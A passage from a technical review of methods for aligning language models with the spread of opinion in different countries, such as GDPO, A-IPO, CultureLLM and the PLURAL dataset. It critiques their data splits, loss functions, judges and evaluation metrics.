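The test sets are small, though. They contain 10% of the items, which is about 57 for Egypt, 71 for Japan and 31 for China. One item is worth almost two percentage points of accuracy in Egypt and more than three in China. If all five seeds share the same test items, averaging over seeds reduces the noise from training but not the noise from having so few questions. The paper also doesn't say whether a question held out for one country was held out for the others. A model trained on the top answer in Nigeria would have an advantage on the same question in Egypt.

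Their simulations support the method more clearly, though not in every case. The simulations used 300 pairs labelled by two artificial groups according to a known reward formula, and results were averaged over 20 runs. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size, so that pairs from the smaller group counted more, did nearly as well as the robust method. When one group was also harder to learn, the robust versions usually did better, but in one variant GR-IPO overfitted and chose actions further from the best ones than ordinary IPO did. Ramesh and colleagues also say that favouring the worst case can lower average performance, and they offer a version of the objective that mixes the two.

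### A probability vector as target, and one answer per label

The labels in Ramesh and colleagues' survey experiment record only each country's most common answer, so they can't "align the LLM to the probability vector corresponding to each country", which is the experiment's stated goal. Fine-tuning teaches the model that answer, preference training rewards it, and both accuracy measures test whether the model ranks it above another option. The evaluation doesn't compare the model's probabilities with the survey's.

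Their choice of IPO over DPO doesn't preserve the vector either. At $\beta = 0.01$, IPO's fixed target for the gap between the two gains is 50 on a logarithmic scale. A model that reached it, starting from equally likely letters, would favour the top answer by odds of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ to one. They lowered the learning rate whenever the validation loss stopped improving, and a real model may well settle far short of that gap. Still, the setting that worked best for them trains the model toward always giving the majority answer.

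In this experiment, "worst-served group" means only the country whose most common answer the model is worst at ranking first. The method protects Egypt against a model that has mainly learned Nigeria's answers, but it does nothing for the 40% of Egyptians who disagree with their country's majority.

### Proportional labels and a stated opinion

Yao and colleagues wanted to represent disagreement within a country, and trained separate models for the United States (469 questions), Pakistan (219) and South Africa (162). They told GPT-3.5 to write the questions and replies as small talk set in the relevant country, without copying the answer options word for word.

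The replies vary in how well they fit the survey options. One question asks about taking part in some political or social activity, and its options include "have done in the past year" and "have done in the more distant past". The reply for the second option refers to online campaigns "last year".

Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), splits an answer into an opinion and a reply that voices it. Yao and colleagues call the opinion a belief. With $x$ for the question, $b$ for the belief and $y$ for the reply,

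$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid b, x)$$

The first factor is how often the model adopts each opinion, and the second is what it writes after adopting one. To reply, the model picks an opinion at random according to its own probabilities and then writes a response that matches it. The survey shares are a target for the first factor only.

Yao and colleagues add six new tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each of six classes of opinion, to make the first factor easy to measure. The model starts with one of these belief tokens, continues with the wording of the answer ("somewhat bad job") and then gives the reply. They sorted 373 different answers into the six classes, roughly by how strongly each agrees with the statement in the question. Some of the sorting is arbitrary. For example, "keep troops in Iraq" is in class 4 and "remove its troops" is in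 class 2, while "next 10 years" shares class 5 with "very good job". The don't-knows are in class 0, which is supposed to hold the weakest agreement. If two answers to the same question fell in one class, they would have the same token and could not be distinguished by it.

The training loss has two parts. The calibration loss is

$$\ell_{\text{cal}} = \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(b_0 \mid x),\; p^*\big) - \log p_\theta(b \mid x)$$

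Here $b_0$ is the belief token and $p^*$ is the list of survey shares. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. For the climate question, the KL term pulls the probabilities of all five answer tokens towards their survey shares at once, including 56% for class 4 and 24% for class 2. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the belief drawn for the pair, including both its token and its wording.

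The belief-conditioned loss is the DPO loss with one change, which is that the winner's belief is now part of the prompt:

$$\ell_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w \mid b_w) - g(y_l \mid b_w)\,]\big)$$

$g(y \mid b_w)$ is the gain of a reply over the reference model when the reply follows a statement of $b_w$, the belief that the winning reply expresses. Suppose "somewhat good" beats "somewhat bad" in one pair and loses to it in another. Under ordinary DPO, the two pairs have identical prompts and contradictory labels. Under GDPO, the same model can satisfy both pairs, because it learns to prefer the positive reply after "somewhat good" and the negative reply after "somewhat bad". In their conference slides, Yao and colleagues describe this change as one from "Instance-level to Distributional-level Alignment".

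The extra cost is small. A pass through the data with GPT-2 Large took 13.3 minutes with DPO and 15.5 with GDPO.

### How close each method came to the survey

Yao and colleagues measured the average JSD between the survey shares and the model's probabilities for the belief. They prepared a smaller dataset for the smaller model and a larger one for the larger model, so a difference between the models may partly come from the data.

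| Country | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States | Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan | Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa | Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

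The US figures for Pythia-2.8B are easier to interpret as errors on the climate question, assuming the distance uses natural logarithms. Moving 15 percentage points from "somewhat good" to "somewhat bad" gives a JSD of 0.122, the value for supervised fine-tuning. Moving 8 points gives roughly GDPO's 0.068. Reaching DPO's 0.352 would require raising "somewhat good" from 56% to 96% and shrinking the other answers in proportion. These conversions give only a sense of scale, because the figures are averages over many kinds of questions, but DPO's error is clearly much larger than the other two.

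DPO started from the fine-tuned model, so it undid most of what the fine-tuning had achieved. Yao and colleagues saw the distance rise quickly early in DPO training. The algebra for these labels predicts an increase, because with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that already resembles the survey, DPO should push the top answer close to 100%.

GPT-4o, given five examples in the prompt, had a JSD of 0.528 for the United States. I don't think this result shows the limit of prompting.

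GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, so it gave its most likely answer to a question every time and couldn't reproduce the split in a divided population, however accurately it had learned the figures.

### Where GDPO's gain comes from

The preference pairs in GDPO don't include survey shares. Each prompt contains the winner's belief, so the reply that matches it always wins, whether 6% or 56% of the country holds that belief. The shares affect how often each belief appears in the training data, but the belief-conditioned loss has no term for how likely the model is to adopt a belief. Only the calibration loss has that term, and it uses the survey percentages directly.

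Yao and colleagues tested the two losses separately. The calibration loss alone greatly reduced the distance to the survey, while the belief-conditioned loss alone did not calibrate the model. Almost all of the improvement in JSD therefore came from the calibration loss, which doesn't need preference pairs, so the improvement is weak evidence that simulated labels can teach a distribution. The calibration loss closely resembles methods that train on the survey percentages without preference pairs.

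The comparison with the other methods is uneven for the same reason. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use only randomly drawn survey answers, whose shares differ somewhat from the true shares. GDPO avoids this sampling error because it uses the exact percentages. The smaller US dataset has about 31 training pairs per question. For a question with five answers, the JSD between the shares in 31 draws and the true shares is typically about 0.12, so a model that learned its labels perfectly would still show an error of that size. In the larger dataset, with 377 pairs per question, the JSD falls to about 0.03.

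The pairs probably improve the match between opinion and reply. Yao and colleagues had a GPT-4o model judge whether each reply expressed the belief that the trained model had just stated. For Pythia-2.8B and the United States, 47% of replies did so after supervised fine-tuning, 47% after DPO and 58% after GDPO. They don't report this measure for the two losses separately, so attributing the gain to the pairs is a guess.

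The low JSD describes only the belief token at the start of the answer. If 42% of the replies that follow don't express that belief, a user who reads only the replies may see a spread of opinion quite different from the survey's.

The reward margins also need careful interpretation. Under DPO, they stayed negative for pairs won by the least common answer, as they should if the model fits proportional labels well. Under GDPO, they rose both for those pairs and for pairs won by the most common answer, which Yao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the method learns minority preferences. But a GDPO margin compares the two replies after the model has stated the minority view. A positive margin shows that the model can give a reply that fits that view once it has stated it. This is useful, but the model could still state the view far too rarely.

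### 176,905 pairs from 469 questions

The 176,905 pairs in the larger US training set come from only 469 survey questions. Pairs from the same question differ in phrasing, reply style and which two answers they compare, but they all carry the same list of percentages. The dataset is therefore closer to 469 examples than to 176,905 for learning how Americans answer questions outside the survey.

The meaning of a low JSD depends on what the 22,199 US test pairs contain. If they come from questions that never appeared in training, a low JSD shows that the model can predict American opinion on new issues. If they rephrase the same 469 questions, it shows that the model can recognise a reworded question and recall its percentages.

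Yao and colleagues don't state how they split the data, but their counts suggest that they split it by phrasing or by individual pair, not by whole question. In the larger datasets for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, the training set is 79.95% of the total, the evaluation set 10.02% and the test set 10.03%. Splitting by whole question would be unlikely to match this closely across countries. South Africa has 162 questions, so moving one from training to test would change each set's share by about 0.6 percentage points. Phrasings and pairs are small enough units to produce these figures. This is an inference from the totals, which the released code could confirm or refute.

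If it is right, the model could have memorised the percentages, and GDPO's 0.068 would measure recall. Preference training ran for up to 20 passes through the data, with about 377 pairs per question, so GDPO could train on a question's exact percentages up to about 7,500 times before it was tested on a rewording.

The finding about DPO still holds, because DPO ended up far from the survey even though it trained on the same phrasings of the same questions, and unseen questions would hardly have been easier. The comparison between GDPO and supervised fine-tuning is more vulnerable, because exact percentages should help most on questions whose percentages the model has already seen.

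The remedy is to hold out whole questions, with all their phrasings and answers, as Zhao and colleagues did with their answer options. This may still be too easy a test when a pollster has asked almost the same question in several years or about several countries, and holding out entire topics would be stricter. Reporting the number of questions alongside the number of pairs would also help, since more calls to GPT-3.5 can increase the number of pairs without limit.

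### Film reviews in place of generated replies

Yao and colleagues ran a second test with replies written by people, using Amazon reviews of 692 films. The prompt gives a film's title, genre and plot, the belief is a rating from 1 to 5, and the reply is a review. Each review is the preferred reply in one pair, and the rejected reply is a random review of the same film with a different rating. The larger training set has 73,804 pairs.

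GDPO again had the lowest JSD of the three trained methods on both models, and its reviews matched their ratings most often. GPT-4o mini judged the match using three merged rating classes, because it recovered the exact rating of a real review only 70% of the time but the correct class 88% of the time.

This removes a weakness of the survey dataset, because the person who wrote the review also gave the rating. But the pairs still aren't human preferences, because no reviewer compared two reviews. The labels depend on the assumption that people prefer their own text to a review by someone who rated the film differently. In one of the printed examples, the winning review gives a documentary the lowest rating because the disc skipped. A model trained on this review learns to associate a bad opinion of the film with a complaint about a faulty DVD.

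The target distributions are also weaker than those of a survey. The percentages in the two printed examples are consistent with 17 and 13 reviews, while a national survey covers about a thousand adults, and Amazon reviewers are self-selected. The test shows that GDPO works on text by real people, but it doesn't address whether the ratings represent any wider population.

### Later work on the same construction

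In 2025, *A-IPO* reused the two-stage construction for its dataset GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, along with the same two models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. Its method adds a module that infers the intention behind a prompt, and gives a reply extra reward for resembling that intention. *A-IPO* criticizes GDPO, among other things, for requiring beliefs to be defined beforehand, whereas its own intentions are meant to be learned jointly during training.

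On the new dataset, the method had the best result on all four measures. With GPT-2 Large it had a win rate of 53.2%, compared with 49.3% for GDPO and 48.8% for DPO. With Pythia-2.8B the figures were 47.4%, 45.3% and 44.2%. The measures do not include JSD, so the experiment does not show whether any of the three models produced opinions in the survey's proportions.

GDPO's large lead over DPO in the original experiment was in JSD. This experiment doesn't measure how well the models match the shares, and the two methods are within two points of each other on every measure it does use. On consistency with the intention, Pythia-2.8B did slightly better with DPO (68.3) than with GDPO (67.6). The results are as one would expect if most of GDPO's benefit comes from the calibration loss.

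*A-IPO* also treats a wider margin between winner and loser as an improvement in itself, and proves that its extra reward widens the margin whenever the winner is closer to the intention. A wider margin is the wrong goal for proportional labels. If 56% of a country holds one view and 24% another, a model trained on those labels should favor the first over the second at odds of 7 to 3. A method that keeps widening the margin pushes the model toward always choosing the more common view, as majority labels do.

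Other researchers have since changed the data more than the loss function. In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues used data from individual respondents, which country shares leave out, and mainly trained an eight-billion-parameter model.

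## Pairs built from individual respondents: the PLURAL dataset

Country-level answer shares don't show which answers came from the same people. Suppose half of a country agrees that adult children must look after their ageing parents, and half agrees that work should always come first. If the same people hold both views, half the country is torn when a good job would mean leaving a sick mother, and the other half has no strong commitment either way. If different people hold them, half would stay, half would go, and nobody would be torn. The answer shares are the same in both cases, so a dataset built from them can't reflect the difference.

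PLURAL, which Agarwal and colleagues released in July 2026, starts from the individual rows of the IVS, each of which contains one person's answers. An earlier project instead kept even less information than the share of respondents who gave each answer.

### One answer per culture

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 questions from the World Values Survey and defines nine cultures by language, giving each culture one correct answer to each question. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the answer is "disagree" for English and "strongly agree" for Arabic. Where several countries share a language, the answers of representative countries are averaged, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic. The average can be an answer that hardly anyone gave, such as a middle answer when half the respondents strongly agree and half strongly disagree.

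Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the rewordings with each culture's answer attached, rather than on pairs. This cost about $6 per culture. They used a similarity filter to keep the meaning fixed, but it can't have been very strict, because one of the rewordings they print changes a question about making one's parents proud to include the goal to "bring vanity to my parents".

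The resulting models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, mostly on classification tests such as detecting hate speech, offensive language and spam in the relevant language. A model can get better at detecting Turkish spam without its advice reflecting Turkish values, so a test of 65 open-ended questions, with Gemini Pro as the judge, is more relevant. The tuned models did better on that test for eight of the nine cultures.

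Later, *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on World Values Survey data alone can make a model's adaptations to different cultures more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding scenario-based narratives made the adaptations more distinct. PLURAL turns every survey answer into a scenario.

### From 59 groups of questions to a request for advice

Agarwal and colleagues arranged the IVS items into 59 groups of related questions. Two of them then labelled each group independently, using the psychologist Milton Rokeach's distinction between beliefs about how people ought to behave, beliefs about how the world is, and foundational beliefs such as belief in God. They agreed on 47 groups. They kept all 35 groups that at least one of them had put in the first category, then added six more after a second look at the rest, for a total of 41.

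Next they sampled 100 respondents per country, in proportion to the country's mix of sex, age and education. To choose that number, they drew 10,000 samples at each candidate size and measured how far each sample's demographic mix was from the country's. For every country in the IVS, at least 99% of the 100-respondent samples were off by less than five percentage points in total.

This criterion covers demographics but not opinions. With 100 people, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, compared with about three for a typical national sample of 1,000. If a country splits 56 to 44 on a question, about one in ten samples of 100 people will show the minority view ahead. Stratifying the sample helps a little, to the extent that sex, age and education predict the answer. Building more pairs from the same people does not reduce this error, so the 18,096 pairs in the training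 set for India are still subject to the sampling error of 100 respondents.

A language model then uses one person's profile and answers to one group of questions to write five triplets, each with a first-person request for advice and two opposed positions. Under its instructions, the model must use specific situations, take sides, and do more than restate the survey question. The losing position must also be a proper argument for the other view, often framed as advice.

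A second prompt then expands each position into a full reply. It includes only the request and the position, leaving out any other information about the respondent and which side is meant to win. This reduces the risk that the winning replies are better written than the losing ones.

Five triplets from 41 groups for 2,000 people would be 410,000, so the advertised total of roughly 500,000 must include something more.

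### A Brazilian respondent and an unofficial strike

One of the pairs in the paper's appendix comes from a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education, living in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. In the generated request, the user's coworkers at a factory are planning an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents this month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The winning reply tells her to stay out of the strike and report the hazards to the personnel department or a government safety agency. The losing reply points out that management can't fire everyone and argues for striking.

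The appendix gives her demographics with the pair but not her survey answers. The survey lists political actions, including joining an unofficial strike, and asks whether people have done each one, might do it or would never do it. The winning reply fits the answer "would never do".

If that was her answer, nearly everything else in the pair is invented. She may think unofficial strikes are wrong, or she may have no employer to strike against. The preferred reply cites legal risk and family stability, and DPO trains the model to favor those arguments along with the conclusion. The label is also correct only if a person who would never strike wants an assistant to advise against striking, even after two accidents in a month.

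The winning reply also contains a leftover from the pipeline. It gives advice "based on the position you've shared", but that position came from the expansion prompt, not the user.

In some pairs, it is harder to tell which survey answer separates the two replies. In the other printed example, an Indian rice farmer asks whether to switch to a crop that needs less water. The winning reply says yes and the losing reply says no, but both appeal to his duty to feed people.

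### What keeping a person's answers together achieves

The pipeline processes each group of questions separately, so a pair can reflect only combinations of answers from the same group. A scenario can combine the Brazilian respondent's view of strikes with her view of petitions or boycotts, if the same group covers them, but not with her views on religion or family. Researchers can still combine answers across groups afterwards, because the dataset includes each participant's value profile.

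Training then discards more, as it does whenever people with nearly the same prompt disagree. The strike request doesn't reveal that the user is a Brazilian woman in her fifties, but of the 50 pairs that Agarwal and colleagues checked by hand, 78% mentioned a demographic detail such as age or occupation.

One could measure the benefit of keeping each respondent's answers together by shuffling the answers to each question among the respondents of a country, then generating new pairs and retraining. Shuffling leaves every share unchanged but breaks up the combinations of answers. If the shuffled version did equally well, country shares would have been enough. Agarwal and colleagues compare PLURAL with prompting, another preference dataset and invented personas, but those comparisons don't show whether country shares are enough.

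### How much of the survey is left in the pairs

Before training anything, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the pairs preserved the differences between countries. They took 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. For each pair, they converted both replies into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and subtracted the losing reply's embedding from the winning reply's. They averaged these differences to get one list of numbers per respondent, then used a simple classifier to predict the respondent's country from that list.

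The classifier placed 78.0% of the 500 respondents correctly using the pairs, compared with 89.4% using their survey answers directly. Guessing would give 20%. Converting the answers to text therefore loses some information but keeps most of it.

Without the subtraction, place names and other local details would reveal the country. Subtracting removes whatever the two replies share, but it leaves local details that appear mainly in the winning replies. The generated texts use Japanese concepts such as *oyakoko* (devotion to one's parents), and if these terms tend to appear on the traditional side of an argument, the classifier can rely on them without learning the values behind them.

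The second check concerns diversity within each country. Agarwal and colleagues computed the distance between every two respondents from the same country, once from the survey answers and once from the pairs. After comparing the two sets of distances, they conclude that the pairs preserve the original diversity. But the two kinds of distance have different units, so the researchers first divided each by its average over the whole dataset. The result would therefore be the same if the language models had made everyone half as different from everyone else. The random choice of scenarios also adds distance in the pairs between respondents who gave identical answers. The check can show that a country didn't lose far more diversity than the others, but not that the pairs preserve the original amount.

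Agarwal and colleagues also checked for stereotyped scenarios. Among respondents with similar demographics and values, only 3.3% of the pairs of requests were similar in meaning, by a threshold the team confirmed by reading examples. Of the 50 preference pairs they checked by hand, 49 agreed with the respondent's answers, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about one in ten. They also found occasional errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where cannabis is illegal.

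### Training five country models

Agarwal and colleagues then trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of the five countries, using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a single pass through the data. They trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model.

To test whether the values carried over beyond the IVS, they scored the models against GLOBE, a study of 17,370 managers in 62 societies published in 2004. GLOBE rates each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, including power distance (how far people accept that power should be concentrated at the top) and performance orientation (how far a society rewards achievement). *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned these dimensions into 900 requests for a decision, 100 per dimension. For example, one request is to decide whether bonuses should depend on merit or be equal for everyone in the same role. People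 wrote 90 of the requests and GPT-4 wrote the other 810.

A judge model rates each reply from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. With $\hat\mu_{m,d}$ for model $m$'s average rating on dimension $d$ and $\mu^*_{c,d}$ for the score of country $c$ in the GLOBE survey, the error is

$$\text{MAE}_{m,c} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \big|\hat\mu_{m,d} - \mu^*_{c,d}\big|$$

Training on PLURAL reduced this error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). General knowledge didn't decline. The Brazilian model scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up from 63.2% before training.

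Prompting reduced the error much less. Telling the model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Giving the model the country's GLOBE scores had inconsistent effects and often worked no better than giving it nothing, even though those were the numbers it was supposed to match. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and a current one might follow such a list far better. Gains from training also varied with the base model. For Brazil, the error fell by 6.7% with Qwen-2.5-7B and 6.0% with Qwen-2.5-14B, though the settings were not tuned for either model.

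The judge, GPT-5 Mini, was also one of the models that wrote the pairs. Training may therefore have taught Llama to express values in the form this judge most readily recognises. Agarwal and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of two stronger models on 500 replies and found close agreement, but they didn't compare them with human ratings. They relied instead on Karinshak and colleagues' validation of the judge's instructions.

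Karinshak and colleagues validated a weighted combination of four models, with weights fitted to 144 human-rated replies. On another 72 replies, its ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.64 points on average. Averaging over 100 requests would mostly cancel random errors of that size but would not remove a consistent bias, and their result can't rule out such a bias in a different judge used alone.

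### How much of the gain is specific to the country

For India, training reduced the error by 27.7%, from 1.304 to 0.943. The trained model was still almost twice as far from India's GLOBE profile as the five countries' profiles are from each other on average (0.494). The reduction measures movement toward a target, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns is not the same as fidelity to it. That paper classes PLURAL as steerable pluralism at the level of countries.

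Much of that movement probably had little to do with India. The five trained models were very close together, at an average distance of 0.089. The error is the same kind of distance, so by the triangle inequality, another country's model can't be further from India's profile than the Indian model's error of 0.943 plus the distance between the two models. For a model at the average distance, that limit is 1.032, still 21% below the untrained model's error. A model trained on Brazilian or Japanese respondents would achieve at least three-quarters of the Indian model's improvement if it were at that average distance. Scoring every country's model against every other country's profile would give the exact figure.

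The ratings of untrained models suggest one possible source of a shared gain. Karinshak and colleagues found that American models averaged 4.5 on performance orientation and Chinese models 4.4, while managers scored 6.1 in the United States and 5.7 in China. Pairs that make a model reward achievement more would therefore bring it closer to both countries. PLURAL reduced the error on performance orientation, among other dimensions. A mismatch between how managers fill in a questionnaire and how a judge rates advice would have a similar effect, because any shift that happened to correct it would look like progress in every country.

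Agarwal and colleagues chose Brazil for the Qwen experiments partly because its profile is further from the global average than India's, so a model couldn't do well there merely by becoming more average.

### The models resemble each other more than the countries do

DPO retained 18% of the variation between countries, measured as the distance between the trained models divided by the distance between the real profiles. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning replies alone retained 23% after one pass and 30% after two. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the loss to the training method, since fine-tuning preserved more variation from the same data.

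The algebra of DPO offers one explanation. Suppose 90% of one country and 60% of another favour the same one of two replies. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that finds both replies equally likely, ideal DPO training would raise the probability of that reply to almost 100% for the first country and 98% for the second. A 30-point difference would shrink to less than two points. If the countries had majorities on opposite sides, the difference would grow, so the net effect depends on how often majorities agree. The evaluation also compresses differences, because greedy decoding (temperature 0, as in the GPT-4o test on GlobalOpinionQA) hides how strongly a model favours a reply.

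Too little training is another possible cause. All five models started from the same model, which had 0% of the variation, and were trained for one pass through the data. Supervised fine-tuning retained more after a second pass, and DPO might have as well. The methods are only five points apart after one pass each, so comparing DPO's 18% with the 30% for supervised fine-tuning after two passes overstates the difference.

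An error score hardly reflects this kind of loss, so a method can score well on accuracy while removing much of what distinguishes countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed this with real survey distributions in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. They measured how far each country's distribution lies from the average of all countries, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance. Then they moved every country's distribution 20% of the way toward that average. The divergence between countries fell to 62% of its original level, but the error introduced was only 0.5% of a language model's typical error when imitating those countries.

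Their percentages can't be compared directly with PLURAL's 18%, because the divergence scales roughly with the square of the distance. On their scale, 18% would be closer to 3%.

### Survey answers and invented personas

Language models already generate most of the scenario, so perhaps they could generate the person too. Agarwal and colleagues tested this for India with PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic character descriptions. They ran the personas through the same two-stage pipeline, then compared training on 5,000 of the resulting pairs with training on 5,000 pairs from PLURAL.

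| Training data for India | Error against GLOBE | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 pairs from invented personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 PLURAL pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All PLURAL pairs | 0.943 | −27.7% |

This comparison is the best evidence that the survey answers contribute something. The same models wrote both sets of pairs, and the same judge evaluated them, so the overlap between writer and judge can't easily explain the gap between 7.0% and 18.1%, though it could account for some of the 7.0%. The personas also had the advantage of variety, with about 1,300 characters compared with PLURAL's 100 Indian respondents.

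The comparison is somewhat biased against invented personas, though. Agarwal and colleagues selected every persona whose description contained the string "india", which would also match someone from Indiana. PLURAL's respondents are representative of India's population by age and education, but nothing ensured that the selected personas were. A stronger test would invent personas with the same demographics as the 100 respondents and leave out only the respondents' answers. The experiment also covers only India, the country where PLURAL did best.

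The results of Chae and colleagues make it plausible that persona data would be worse at distinguishing countries, although they studied prompting and did no training. They had four models answer survey questions as 300 simulated people per country. Detailed personas built from a fixed list of attributes understated the differences between countries, with divergence at only 14% to 59% of the human level. When the prompt said only that the respondent was born and lives in the country, the models exaggerated the differences, with divergence at 184% to 501% of the human level. Short personas based on PersonaHub came closer, at 44% to 99%. The low divergence with detailed personas may come partly from the study's design, which drew their attributes without regard to country.

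### Little change on gender egalitarianism

PLURAL reduced the error on seven of the nine GLOBE dimensions, averaged over the five countries. The models got worse on humane orientation, which covers generosity and kindness to others. They barely changed on gender egalitarianism, even though untrained models tend to have the most room to improve there. Karinshak and colleagues found that American models scored 6.8 on gender egalitarianism, compared with 5.1 for American managers, and Chinese models scored 6.2, compared with 3.7 for Chinese managers.

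Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training limits how closely models match some countries. A closer match would require replies that endorse unequal rights to work, which current models have learned to avoid. They leave open whether a model should give such replies.

Greedy decoding may also hide some of the change. If a reply that favours men for a job starts with a probability of 1% and DPO multiplies its odds by ten, its probability rises to about 9%, but in a choice between two replies, greedy decoding would still always select the other one. The models that wrote the pairs have had safety training and may have toned down the inegalitarian replies. Reading the pairs built from respondents who said that men should have priority for jobs would show whether this happened.

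### What 176 evaluators judged

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific. Each person saw ten scenarios, each with two unlabelled replies. One reply came from the PLURAL model for that person's country, and the other came from either the untrained Llama or a model trained on Community Alignment, the human-labelled dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The table gives the estimated probability that an evaluator picked the PLURAL reply.

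| Country | Evaluators | Against untrained Llama | Against Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 68 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Brazil | 75 | 0.58 (not significant) | 0.52 (not significant) |
| Japan | 33 | 0.71 | no model |
| All | 176 | 0.66 | 0.57 (not significant) |

Neither result from Brazil, which had the most evaluators, is distinguishable from chance. The human evaluations therefore support PLURAL in two of the three countries. In both, the evaluators are a poor match for the population. In India, for example, 52 of the 68 were under 30 and 53 were men.

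Agarwal and colleagues also picked prompts on which the two models' scores were far apart. This makes the choice easier and saves evaluators from comparing near-identical replies, but it means the 0.66 probability applies to prompts where training made a large difference. The probability would presumably be closer to one half on an ordinary prompt.

The evaluators chose the reply that was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not the one they liked better. That criterion suits a model meant to represent a country, and a skewed sample can apply it better than it can represent the country's own preferences. But it favours replies that fit what people recognise as national character. One Indian evaluator called a reply "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp group for keeping a large family in touch.

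A second question asked which reply was closer to the evaluator's own values. Agarwal and colleagues didn't analyse these answers because they considered the sample too small to estimate what a population prefers. The two questions can have different answers. One Japanese evaluator explained that Japanese society values harmony and unity, but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

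## What pairwise labels lose about a population

Suppose two populations judge the same three replies, A, B and C. In the polarised population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In the mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Both populations split evenly between any two of the replies, so pairwise votes can't distinguish them, however many a researcher collects. But B is nobody's first choice in the polarised population and the first choice of a third of people in the mixed one. A model meant to answer as its population would should therefore never give B for the polarised population, but should give it a third of the time for the mixed one.

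Labels drawn by answer share, as described earlier, would distinguish the two populations. With those labels, the odds of $i$ over $j$ are $p_i/p_j$, so anyone who knows the rule can work back to the percentages. The rule counts only people whose favourite is in the pair, so B would lose every pair in the polarised population and win half of them in the mixed one. Annotators also vote on pairs that don't include their favourite, and those extra votes hide the difference.

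Researchers therefore need to know the rule to recover the shares. Suppose a dataset compares three replies, A, B and C, and every pair splits evenly. If the researcher drew winners by share and losers at random, the three shares are equal. If the researcher drew both replies from the survey, the even splits carry no information about the shares. If annotators voted, B's share could be anything from zero to one half.

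Answer shares also lose information, because they count only first choices. In the polarised population, they would show 0% for B but not that B is everyone's second choice. A label based on first choices would record a unanimous preference for A over B, although half the people prefer B to A.

### An upper limit for each share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work out how much pairwise votes reveal about first choices. Write $P(i \succ j)$ for the fraction of people who prefer reply $i$ to reply $j$, and $w_i$ for the fraction whose first choice is $i$. Everyone in that second fraction votes for $i$ in every pair, so it can't be larger than the reply's worst win rate:

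$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(i \succ j)$$

Every set of shares that could have produced the votes falls within these limits, but some sets within them may still be impossible, because complete rankings place additional constraints on the win rates. Kim and colleagues leave those constraints out to keep the calculation manageable.

In one example, reply A beats replies B and C, and B beats C, each by two to one. With these votes, A can be the favourite of at most 2/3 of people, and B and C of at most 1/3 each. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BAC and CAB would produce these votes, and each reply would be the favourite of a third of people. A population in which two thirds rank the replies ABC and one third rank them CBA would produce the same votes, but B would be nobody's favourite.

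With only two replies the limits add up to one, so the votes determine the shares exactly. The loss begins with the third reply.

Their algorithm gives each reply a probability proportional to its limit, $\pi(i) = u_i / \sum_j u_j$. In the example, this gives 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Each reply's probability is at least three quarters of its share of first choices, whichever population is the real one. In general, the guaranteed fraction is $1/\sum_j u_j$, which a developer can compute from the votes alone.

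Kim and colleagues justify the algorithm with four axioms, which are properties that a rule for turning rankings into reply probabilities should have:

- Monotonicity: if someone moves a reply up in their ranking, its probability doesn't fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks one reply above another, it gets at least as much probability.
- Population-proportional alignment: each reply's probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its share of first choices, with $\alpha$ above zero.
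- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its rankings can raise its favourite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size, and can reach 100% only if it is the whole population.

Picking a person at random and giving their favourite reply would satisfy all four, but it requires knowing people's first choices. The algorithm satisfies all four using only votes, but it limits manipulation loosely. A group with 30% of the population might still push its favourite to 65%.

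Two standard methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), fail the last two axioms. RLHF, the older method, uses a separate reward model. NLHF looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in pairwise votes. When nothing ties the model to a reference model, both methods turn a 51–49 split into 100–0.

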